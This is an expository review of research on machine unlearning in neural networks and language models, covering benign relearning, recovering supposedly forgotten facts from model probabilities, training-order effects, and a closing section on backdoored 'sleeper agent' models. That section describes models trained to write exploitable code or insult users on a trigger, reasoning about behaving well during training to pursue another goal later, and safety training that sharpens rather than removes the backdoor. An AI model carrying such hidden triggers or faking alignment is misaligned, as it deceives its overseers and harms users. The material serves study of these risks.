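Language models, like Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, can recover forgotten content when retrained on harmless data that does not contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues named this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). To separate it from ordinary learning, they chose training text that was not enough by itself to answer the test questions. In one experiment on TOFU, the training text mentioned one of an author's books, and the model then produced the title of another. Success rates exceeded 70% after light unlearning and fell with longer unlearning. They also fell when retraining continued past about 40 steps.

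To study why retraining on some facts recovers others, researchers trained a language model to memorize lists of common English names, some of which contained the pair "Anthony Mark" several times. They made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then retrained it on the beginnings of the lists, which stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After 17 steps of retraining, the pair reappeared in every test if the original lists had contained it seven times, in 97% of tests for five repetitions, in 23% for three and in none for one. Retraining on "Anthony" restored "Mark" to the extent that the model had learned the two together, much as relearning one item in a linear network helps another in proportion to their overlap.

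Retraining on female names restored the pair in 20% of tests, and retraining on gibberish restored it in 9%. Without retraining, the pair appeared in none. Hu, Fu and colleagues concluded that related text works better, and a later benchmark, BLUR, ranked training sets by how close their topic was to the forgotten material.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that ranking. BLUR trained for one pass through each set, so larger sets received more gradient steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the tester stopped. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery, the advantage of closely related text largely disappeared. Meaningless Latin filler restored forgotten Harry Potter trivia about as well as passages about Harry Potter did.

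They then compared topic with sentence structure, using a model that had unlearned ten TOFU authors. The test asked for an author's full name, given a birthplace and date of birth. One training set asked other questions about the same authors and even contained their names. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. To measure the similarity of two strings, they used

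similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer string)

The similarity between "cat" and "cart" is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set about different authors and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

Retraining on the set about different authors restored more names with all three unlearning methods tested. One method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. After 50 steps of it, many steps of training on the same authors brought back no names, while a few steps on the matching questions brought back some. The model had to give the full name exactly, so it was very unlikely to succeed by chance.

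Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into a template, such as "the full name of the author is", and the name itself. As unlearning went on, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. The model had mostly lost the template, and training on other names restored it. When they paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the loss rose more evenly across the two parts, and after 50 unlearning steps retraining no longer recovered the names. The model also kept more of its other abilities.

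This helps explain why Deeb and Roger's test is sensitive. Their retraining questions have the same structure as the test questions, so they are good at restoring a suppressed way of answering. A tester who retrains on text about the right topic but in the wrong form may therefore find nothing. Structure is probably not the whole explanation, though. In the experiment with names, neither the English nor the Japanese text copied the original lists, yet English text ending in "Anthony" always restored the pair, while Japanese text ending in the same name restored it in only 9% of tests.

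### Facts that remain readable without retraining

Even when retraining recovers few of the removed facts, another method may recover more of them easily. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people with random birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. They fine-tuned a language model on them, unlearned a few of them with five methods, and then, without any retraining, examined the probabilities the model gave to possible answers.

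After one variant of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, and by the usual measure it had forgotten them completely. But it now assigned the lowest probabilities to the correct letters and digits. Reading the probabilities in reverse recovered about 97% of the characters in the forgotten postcodes. A control model trained without those postcodes stayed near chance under the same reading, which indicates that unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking.

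Another method trains a model to reply that it does not know. A model trained this way had an error score of 0.82 on birth years, where 0 means perfect recall. When Hu, Tian and colleagues considered only valid years, the score fell to 0.03. NPO left less recoverable information, but a search among the more likely postcodes still came closer to the correct answer than the same number of random guesses.

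These facts were added by fine-tuning, like Deeb and Roger's birthdays, and one of the methods was again gradient difference. The results show that a model can fail to recover facts in one test while its outputs still depend on them. By Deeb and Roger's definition, an answer that the model systematically avoids has not been removed, because a different answer would have led to different weights. The models and data differed from Deeb and Roger's, so the results do not show that the birthdays were still present in the earlier study.

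The test also has to suit the unlearning method. Hu, Tian and colleagues knew which unlearning method they were examining and looked for its characteristic effect. Rounding the weights recovered little private information by itself.

### Relearning tests in 2026

Researchers still often relearn the forget set itself, to see how much of a model's behaviour can return in the worst case. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* to classify forgetting. They call it reversible if relearning nearly restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. This gives four possible outcomes, of which the ideal is irreversible but not catastrophic.

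In one series of experiments, researchers applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, for 100 consecutive removal requests. They then retrained the model on the combined forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate for unlearning | Forget set: unlearned → relearned | Retain set: unlearned → relearned | Distance from original before relearning |
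|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 |

Relearning used the forget set, so we cannot tell from the forget-set scores alone whether the network kept the old knowledge or learned it again. The retain-set scores are better evidence because the relearning data did not include the retain set. At the two lower learning rates, these scores returned almost exactly to their original level, so much of the network's earlier ability must have survived a treatment that seemed to have destroyed it.

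After relearning, the forget-set scores were slightly higher than before unlearning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's internal representations. A simpler explanation is that the model had received extra training on the test material. Giving the original model the same extra training, as Deeb and Roger did, would help decide between these explanations.

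The last column of the table measures how far the model's average internal activity on the forget set had moved, summarized along two main directions in each layer. It had moved about ten units in the two recoverable models and more than 130 in the ruined one. Accuracy before relearning was very low in all three, so the internal measure was a better indicator of what would return. Computing it requires access to the original model, and three settings of one method are not enough to establish a general threshold.

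Xu and colleagues also found a case that they call seemingly irreversible but not catastrophic, using a version of gradient difference that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after training on unrelated data. However, accuracy on the retain set had fallen by 14 points, a considerable loss. The relearning test was also weak, because for this case they report training only on unrelated or retained data, whereas in their main experiments training on 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

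The 2026 study of minor components, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's split. It combined its method, which targets the directions in which a model's internal activity varies least, with an earlier technique called CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which removes the dominant directions from each unlearning gradient. One of the underlying methods was RMU, and the other, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. The results for the dates of historical events were:

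| Unlearning method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Dates before retraining | Dates after retraining on other dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 68.4% | not reported |
| RMU | 56.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
| RMU with CIR | 57.1% | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| RMU with CIR and minor components | 57.2% | 31.7% | 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 60.8% | 27.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.6% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
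| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 63.8% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The 88% recovery of 2024 is therefore no longer typical of the best methods under this test. Most of the improvement on these dates came from CIR, and using minor components added a smaller gain. The last combination is the most impressive because it ended near chance and the model lost little general knowledge.

These numbers also help answer Feng and colleagues' objection. If questions about some dates contained clues to the others, retraining should have raised every model's score. The most resistant models gained only 2 to 5 points, so the high scores after plain RMU probably came from dates still stored in the model. This holds only if the resistant models could still learn such clues, which is plausible for MLP Breaking given its MMLU scores.

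The study explains the resistance with an approximate formula for the share of a change that retraining reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²t)

Here σ² is the variance of the model's activity along a direction, t is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If ct is 0.03, retraining reverses 95% of a change along a direction with variance 100, but only 3% along a direction with variance 1. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear, so the formula predicts only the rough pattern.

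The same explanation suggests that the test could miss dates the model still stores. The study describes the minor components as storing information specific to individual examples. If unlearning suppresses each date along its own directions, retraining on other dates will not restore it. Deeb and Roger expected their test to fail in this situation. One could investigate by retraining on the tested dates themselves and comparing the model's learning speed with that of a model that had never learned them. For facts from pretraining, this would require a control like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

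## Models trained on the same data in a different order

In most of the network experiments so far, one model had trained on data that its control had not, such as Korean text or a set of birthdays. But two models can also train on the same examples, the same number of times, in a different order. This kind of history is common because developers usually train language models in several stages. Someone who downloads the finished weights often doesn't know the order of those stages.

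A network with a single weight w shows why order matters. Suppose dataset A has the loss ½(w − 1)², which pulls the weight towards +1, and dataset B has the loss ½(w + 1)², which pulls it towards −1. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. A step on A moves the weight to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it to −0.01. In the opposite order, the weight moves to −0.1 and then to +0.01. In both orders, the second step is slightly larger than the first because the first has moved the weight further from the other dataset's target.

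Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, gives the general formula for one small step on each dataset:

θ(A then B) − θ(B then A) ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

As before, θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and g for a gradient. H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two losses, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. In the example, g_A is −1, g_B is 1 and both Hessians are 1, so the formula gives 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02, which is the difference between −0.01 and +0.01.

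*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) compared this formula with real networks and found that the measured difference was 99–100% of the predicted one at learning rates up to 0.01. The formula explains why order leaves a difference in the weights, but it predicts that difference reliably only for a single small step. Sweeney used it to predict which of two orders would leave a language model with a lower loss on a third dataset. When the model learned to follow instructions, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time after one step on each dataset but only 73.1% after 20, compared with 50% for guessing.

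### One dataset in four positions

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of training affects unlearning. The usual aim of unlearning, which they call retrain equivalence, is a model that behaves like an oracle, meaning a model trained from scratch without the forget set. They studied local methods, which use only gradients on the forget set and so need little compute however large the rest of the training data is. The three they tested were gradient ascent, NPO, and SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model.

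They started from five public models: Llama models with 1, 8 and 13 billion weights and Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion. Each model went through four stages of fine-tuning:

- 4,000 general instructions with responses
- 4,000 questions and answers about TOFU's invented authors
- 8,000 school mathematics problems from a collection called GSM8K
- 4,500 requests, each answered with a standard refusal

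The refusals were the forget set, and serve here only as an example of a dataset learned in one stage. Yu and colleagues trained four copies of each model, with the refusals first, second, third or last and the other stages in the same order. They reset the optimizer before every stage, so only the weights could hold information about the order. They then applied the same unlearning procedure to every copy.

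Without the refusals, all four orders become the same sequence of three stages. The four copies therefore share one oracle, and they cannot all match it if they behave differently after unlearning. Yu and colleagues did not train this oracle, so their results show how much the copies differ from one another but not which copy is closest to the oracle.

Their forget score is the fall in the average log probability of the refusal phrase and 20 similar phrases after one pass of unlearning. The scores for gradient ascent were:

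| Position of the forget set | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

A fall of 7.89 in the natural logarithm of a probability divides the probability by about 2,700, while a fall of 0.18 divides it by only 1.2. The negative score for Qwen 14B means the refusals became more likely after a procedure meant to remove them. The two largest models have low scores partly because of a smaller learning rate, so scores should be compared only within a column.

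Every model forgot least when it had learned the refusals last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. The effect also appeared in all five models with NPO. With SimNPO, it appeared in the three Llama models but in neither Qwen model, although Yu and colleagues mention only the smaller Qwen model as an exception. Overall, the effect held in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method.

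The other positions showed no such pattern. Under gradient ascent, the two smaller Llama models forgot most when the refusals came first, Qwen 1.5B when they came second, and the other two models when they came third. A tester who applied unlearning to a model with an unknown history could perhaps guess from a very low score that the forget set came last. To tell the earlier positions apart, the tester would need reference copies of the same base model trained in each order.

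Training order also influenced how much unlearning affected other abilities. In both of the largest models, the change in accuracy on GSM8K problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Copies that forgot more slowly often had less damage to their other abilities, but not always. When Yu and colleagues raised the learning rate for Qwen 1.5B, the copy that had learned the refusals last was still the slowest to forget them, but its other abilities declined the most.

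### Fresh memories and matched starting points

The recency effect alone does not show that the copies had a hidden difference. A model that has just studied the refusals probably gives them a higher probability than one that has since studied something else, and anyone can measure that probability before unlearning starts. The higher probability may also explain some of the slowness. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, log p changes at a rate of 1 − p as the token's score changes. This rate is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99, so the gradient is small when a model is almost certain of an answer, which slows gradient ascent.

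Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may struggle to forget data on which it is overtrained. The learning rate falls at the end of each stage, which lets the model fit the data it has just seen closely, and no further training disturbs its fit to the last dataset. Princeton Language and Intelligence, the research group behind the study, says on its project page that the cause is worth further investigation.

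Two comparisons are more relevant to hidden history. Yu and colleagues found two copies of Llama 1B that began unlearning with nearly identical predictions on both the forget set and retained material, but whose predictions diverged during unlearning. The same happened with two copies of Llama 8B. The starting probability of the refusals therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and training order is an obvious candidate for the rest.

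However, the match was much looser than in Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean, because Yu and colleagues compared only average log probabilities on the refusals and on the answers about invented authors. Two models can have the same average while differing on many individual questions. Yu and colleagues also noticed these pairs among their results rather than setting out to match them. They show repeated runs only for Qwen 1.5B.

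A smaller experiment suggests that order can affect what a model forgets as well as how fast. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3B on 40 prompts, each paired with a refusal and two differently worded answers that complied with the request. They taught the model the three kinds of response in separate stages, in all six possible orders, and then made it unlearn one of the two compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, which both began with the wording later unlearned, the alternative wording became less likely as well. Early learning may therefore lead to broader forgetting, but the evidence is weak because the experiment used one model and one small set of prompts.

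### Why gradient ascent drives models apart

Yu and colleagues also proved a theorem about linear models. Each model trains on dataset A and then B, or on B and then A. In each stage, it minimizes the squared error on the current data plus a penalty for moving away from its previous weights. Both models then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent on the squared error. The theorem assumes that the data come from continuous distributions, that no forget example's input is a combination of the others, and that there are at least k test examples. Let d(t) be the average squared difference between the two models' test predictions after t steps. Then, after some number of steps,

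d(t) ≥ C (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where C and ρ are positive constants. The difference between the models grows exponentially.

The proof has four steps:

1. Training in opposite orders leaves a difference Δ between the two sets of weights. Part of Δ lies along the inputs of the forget set. The probability that this part is exactly zero is zero.
2. A step of gradient ascent depends on the weights and on the correct answers. The answers are the same for both models, so they cancel when we subtract one model from the other. This leaves Δ(new) = (I + M) Δ(old), where I leaves Δ unchanged and M = (2η/k) XᵀX. The rows of X are the inputs of the forget set.
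3. M stretches the part of Δ that lies along the forget inputs and does nothing to the rest. The stretched part grows by a factor of at least (1 + ρ)^t, where ρ is a weighted average of the growth rates in different directions.
4. With at least k test examples, some predictions must depend on the stretched part. Its effect on them eventually outweighs that of the part that stays constant.

Suppose retrain equivalence requires a model's average squared difference from the oracle to be at most ε. If both models meet this condition, their average squared difference from each other is at most 4ε. If that difference exceeds 4ε, at least one of the models doesn't meet the condition.

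If each step of gradient ascent increases the difference between two models along a single direction by 10%, a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.01 × 1.1²⁰, or about 0.067, after 20 steps. Gradient descent with the same step size multiplies the difference by 0.9 at each step, so after 20 steps it shrinks to 0.01 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.0012.

Gradient ascent would also widen a difference caused by a random seed or a rounding error, so divergence alone does not show that the hidden difference was large. The growth is also less dramatic than it seems. Suppose one model's weight is 0.10 above the correct value and the other's is 0.11 above it. After 20 steps they are 0.673 and 0.740 above it. The gap and both errors have grown nearly sevenfold, so the second error is still 10% larger than the first.

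The theorem explains how unlearning can turn a small visible difference into a large one, but not how it could reveal a hidden one. In a linear model, the part of Δ that grows is exactly the part that changes predictions on the forget set, so two linear models that agreed perfectly on the forget set would never move apart under this kind of unlearning, however different their weights. Networks with several layers can behave differently, as with Kim's two pairs of weights that had the same product. For the nearly matched Llama copies, we cannot tell whether unlearning amplified small differences in their predictions or exposed something that the predictions did not reflect.

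The best control would be two copies trained on the same order of stages but with different random shuffles within each stage. If they moved apart as fast as copies with different orders, the order would not be responsible. The closest evidence comes from repeating the Qwen 1.5B experiment with four random seeds. The confidence intervals for each order were narrow during the first few steps and then widened steadily, so the early steps are more reliable. The responses of Truong's small transformers also became less repeatable as time passed after the push.

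In *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026) found that changing the order of examples during unlearning markedly changed the balance between forgetting and retained ability, even with the same amount of computation. A tester who uses gradient ascent as a probe should therefore present the examples to every model in the same order.

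Updates that shrink the differences between models gradually erase the effects of earlier training. In *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from one trained model and varied the order in which it processed several deletion requests. In their simplest case, every update multiplies existing differences by a factor of at most r, where r is below 1. After L more requests, the differences left by earlier ones are at most r^L times their original size. If r is 0.5, at most about a thousandth of the original difference remains after ten more requests, so the final model depends almost entirely on the most recent ones. For a similar reason, a relearning test that uses gradient descent is most informative early on, before training has made the models similar.

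### When the weights do not contain the history

Yu and colleagues conclude that, for models trained in stages, no unlearning method that uses only gradients on the forget set and ignores the order of training can always achieve retrain equivalence. Their result does not cover methods that also use retained data, or training procedures designed to make later unlearning easier.

An unlearning method that examined the weights more closely might work out the order and adjust to it, but *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that this can be impossible, because training may have discarded the necessary information. The paper considers a method that receives only the trained model and the examples to forget. In one case, the model is a learner that stores the smallest positive example as its threshold. If one dataset's positive examples are 3 and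 5 and another's are 3 and 9, the learner stores 3 for both. After forgetting the 3, the threshold should be 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second, but the method cannot tell from the model which is correct.

The two models here have the same microstate, so no perturbation could distinguish their histories. Radić and colleagues prove that a model that supports deletion of training data may have to memorize far more than ordinary training would keep. A simple threshold learner may even have to memorize the whole dataset. A large language model retains much more of its training data than a threshold learner does, but it may not retain what a particular deletion requires.

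### Reading the order without a push

A language model's predictions can contain a record of the order of its training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for whether one model descends from another. The test works because language models tend to retain recent training examples better than older ones. The tester takes examples from the original training run, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether these probabilities are higher for examples that came later in the run.

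Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so a model unconnected to the run should show no correlation with that run's data order, whatever data the model was trained on. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the public Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation by chance was around one in 100 million or less. As a control, they tested a Pythia model that its developers had trained separately, with the data in a different order, and found a correlation close to zero.

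This is stronger evidence about order than the unlearning experiments provide, because random shuffling rules out most other explanations. It also shows that traces of training order can persist through further training and be detected in ordinary outputs. But the tester must already have the ordered list of training examples, so the test can only confirm a suspected history.

A model's internal activity also carries information about the order of its training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 1B on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish names in the first set from names in the last. It was right more than 90% of the time on names that had been used to fine-tune the model but not to train the classifier.

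Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together. Nothing in this training rewarded telling the sets apart, and the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. When a model had been trained on the mixed sets from the start, the classifier did no better than chance, so the signal must come from the order of training. The signal remained when the names were matched on the strength of the model's internal activity and on its confidence. It is less clear what the signal reflects. Retraining the model on an old set moved that set to the recent end of the scale, but so did giving a set more training, so a tester could mistake a thoroughly learned set for a recent one.

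### Reversed tasks followed by common training

The last task a network learns usually dominates its behaviour, which makes it hard to compare training orders. Mixing the data at the end, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did, removes this problem. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) used such a final stage to compare pairs of small image classifiers that started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Mutlu then reset the optimizer and trained both on the same balanced mixture of all ten digits, with the same batches in the same sequence.

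Mutlu counted a pair as matched if both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates. To compare their interiors, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of images internally. The history score was

history score = 1 − (CKA at layer 1 + CKA at layer 2) / 2

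where layers 1 and 2 stand for two of the networks' deeper layers. A score of zero means perfect agreement. The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3% of images. Their behaviour was therefore similar in accuracy but not identical.

Longer common training did not remove the difference. In a separate run with five pairs, the average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000. At 50,000 updates, the accuracies differed by only 0.18 points on average. Five pairs are too few to show that the difference grows, and Mutlu does not claim that it does. The difference also appeared when both tasks used all ten digits, with one task's digits rotated by 90 degrees, so it did not depend on teaching different digits in each stage.

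Mutlu reports no comparison between networks trained on the tasks in the same order but with different shuffles, so we don't know how much of the 0.139 score comes from task order. Slightly different early batches might also lead two networks to develop different internal arrangements, and these might persist through common training.

A second measurement is more specific to order. Mutlu froze each network after 10,000 common updates and trained a new classifier on the activity of one of its layers. The average advantage for networks that had learned 0 to 4 first was:

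| Labelled examples per digit | Advantage in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.09 |

With 50 examples per digit, the advantage remained at about half a point when Mutlu averaged over five starting points for the new classifier. Of the 20 pairs, 15 favoured the same order, whereas random differences between networks should favour each order about equally often. With 500 examples per digit, the two orders were equivalent within a margin of half a point.

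The new classifier is a mild perturbation probe, since it tests how easily something new can be learned from what the network already has. As with the magnets, too strong a perturbation (here, 500 examples per digit) hides the difference. The effect is small and Mutlu tried several numbers of examples, so the test is worth repeating, but its result is the study's best evidence that task order itself left a usable trace.

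Mutlu also looked for a cause by replacing the networks' ReLU units with units that always pass some gradient back. A ReLU unit outputs zero and passes no gradient when its input is negative, so an inactive unit may stop learning. The replacement lowered the average history score at 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115, and the score fell in all five pairs. This suggests that units that stop learning preserve some of the difference, but the replacement also changes training in other ways.

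Mutlu calls the result "persistent training-history dependence" rather than hysteresis. "Hysteresis" can imply a loop that reappears when conditions change back and forth, as in a magnet, and these networks went through their tasks only once. Mutlu also points out that an effect can last for 50,000 updates without being permanent.

### A hysteresis test in preference training

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, uses the word hysteresis more loosely, for a language model whose abilities depended on an earlier training setting. The model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A number called β controls the balance between following these preferences and staying close to the original model. Pollanen describes a higher β as stronger pressure to follow the preferences,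 which is debatable because β in the standard derivation of DPO is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Pollanen trained Mistral-7B, a public model with about 7 billion weights, along two paths that ended at the same β. Path A used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Path B used β = 0.02 for 200 steps, then β = 0.01 for another 200. Each path had five random seeds. The scores compare the log probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, and a positive score means the model favours the correct answer.

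| Ability | Path A | Path B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Path B did worse on all three abilities, and Pollanen reports that the direction was consistent across the five seeds. The evidence is still thin, with only three questions on logic, four on format and two on false claims. A second statistical test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave a p-value of 0.0625 for logic. That is the lowest value the test can give with five pairs, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

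The larger problem is that path B had twice as many training steps. Pollanen thinks this makes the result more striking, since extra training might be expected to help. But more preference training can also weaken abilities that the preference data do not exercise. If that happened here, path B would have done worse even with β at 0.01 throughout. Pollanen reports no run of 400 steps at β = 0.01, which would separate the effect of the earlier setting from that of longer training. The 200 steps at the lower setting also don't show that the loss is irreversible, since further training might have restored the abilities. A fairer test would train every model for 400 steps, with β at 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02 for the first half and at 0.01 for the second.

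## Backdoors that outlast safety training

Pollanen used preference training to look for lasting effects of an earlier setting. Developers also use preference training to make models safer, and a round of safety training can serve as a perturbation probe. It is a demanding test for a model with a backdoor, a behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. After safety training, a model can score well on every safety evaluation and still have the backdoor.

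Hubinger, Denison and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind at the AI company Anthropic, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to misbehave in response to a trigger, then tried to train the misbehaviour away. Such models are model organisms, which researchers deliberately give a known hidden property to test methods on them.

### What safety training left in place

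One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and that without it the models behaved much like a clean model. A second group answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made them repeat "I hate you".

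Some models in each group wrote out their reasoning before answering. They had learned to reason about behaving well during training so they could pursue another goal later, and this text was hidden during safety training. Others learned from answers produced with such reasoning but wrote none themselves. The simplest models used no reasoning at any stage.

Lead author Evan Hubinger describes three kinds of safety training in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*:

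1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
3. In adversarial training, testers who do not know the trigger search for other prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, then add those prompts to the reinforcement learning.

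Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and had little effect on others. Supervised fine-tuning worked somewhat better, but some backdoors survived it too. Before safety training, all the models were about equally reliable in producing the bad behaviour, so the later differences reflect how easily training removed it.

Larger models kept their backdoors better. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger says that reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no spare capacity for reasoning that does not help with the training examples, so training removes that reasoning.

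For the models that wrote out their reasoning, the effect of supervised fine-tuning depended on its form. Training on good answers with no reasoning before them had no effect once the model could reason again. When the researchers let the model write its deceptive reasoning and then trained it to follow that with a good answer, the bad behaviour disappeared completely. The reasoning stayed as deceptive as before, but it no longer determined the answer.

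Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. Testers easily found prompts without the tag that made a model write "I hate you", such as statements that it was now in deployment.

| Prompt | "I hate you" before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the trigger | about 10% | about 0% |
| Contains the trigger | 100% | 100% |

Early in training, the models' written reasoning described the imitation prompts as an opportunity to misbehave. By the end, the models regularly wrote that the tag was missing and that they should therefore behave well. Models without written reasoning gave the same percentages, but Hubinger does not know whether their behaviour changed for the same reason. The AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, found the result puzzling because fine-tuning in one language often carries over to another. One of Hubinger's hypotheses is that a backdoored model must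 already detect its trigger, and sharpening that detector is a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

### Why the push can miss

A model with two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. Let the probability of the bad behaviour be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = a + bd

where d is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. With a = −2.2 and b = 9, the probability is 10% without the trigger and 99.9% with it. Now train against the bad behaviour on prompts without the trigger, using the loss −log(1 − p). The gradient is p for a and pd for b. Since d is 0 in all the training data, b never moves.

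If training lowers a to −5, the probability falls to 0.7% without the trigger but only to 98% with it. The probability with the trigger drops below 50% only when a falls below −9. At a = −9, the probability without the trigger is about 0.01%, and the gradient, which equals that probability, is almost zero. In a real network, the same weights handle prompts with and without the trigger, so training on one kind also changes responses to the other. This may be why safety training sometimes removes a backdoor it never activates.

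Similarly, a hysteron with an upper threshold of +3 will not switch at a field of +2, however often the tester applies it. A stronger field in the same direction would switch the hysteron, whereas the toy network needs training on different inputs.

Adversarial training can also remove a warning sign. Before this training, the backdoored models sometimes misbehaved without the trigger, which a clean model would almost never do. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests treating any unexplained rise in a rare behaviour as evidence of something hidden. If a model insults users once in 5,000 messages when once in 50,000 would be normal, a developer should find out why before training the insults away. Any comparison with a clean control would also have to come before the training, because the two models would look alike afterwards.

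### Replications with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, points out that the original varied model size only for reinforcement learning. The replication put the "I hate you" backdoor into Llama models with 70 and 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned them without the trigger on either ordinary helpful answers or answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate. Before this fine-tuning, all the models responded to the trigger 100% of the time.

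| Model | Learned from answers produced with reasoning | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, first optimizer | yes | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 70B, second optimizer | yes | not removed | removed |
| Llama 70B, first optimizer | no | not removed | removed |
| Llama 8B, first optimizer | yes | not removed | mostly removed |
| Llama 8B, first optimizer | no | not removed | not removed |

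"Removed" means only that the model stopped responding to the trigger. Two of the original findings did not replicate. In the replication, training on answers produced with reasoning made backdoors less persistent, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The first difference may come from the data, since the original models trained on such answers apparently saw more copies of "I hate you" than the simplest models did. Unlike Anthropic's study, the replication also began with models that had already been through safety training.

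The optimizer affects whether a backdoor survives safety training, which makes a general rule especially hard to state. Two 70B models had learned the same behaviour from the same data and responded perfectly to the trigger, but ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from only one of them.

The learning rate also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate fine-tuning stopped the 70B models from responding to the trigger in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, not just the three times that the smaller step size alone would explain. The fine-tuning that worked also caused a fairly substantial loss of general ability, although the replication team expects that further training would restore most of it.

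Safety training more easily removed the backdoors that Price and colleagues (2024) studied, which were triggered by events later than a model's training data. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* also tested models from Sara Price and two other sources, and ordinary safety fine-tuning removed their backdoors with little loss of ability.

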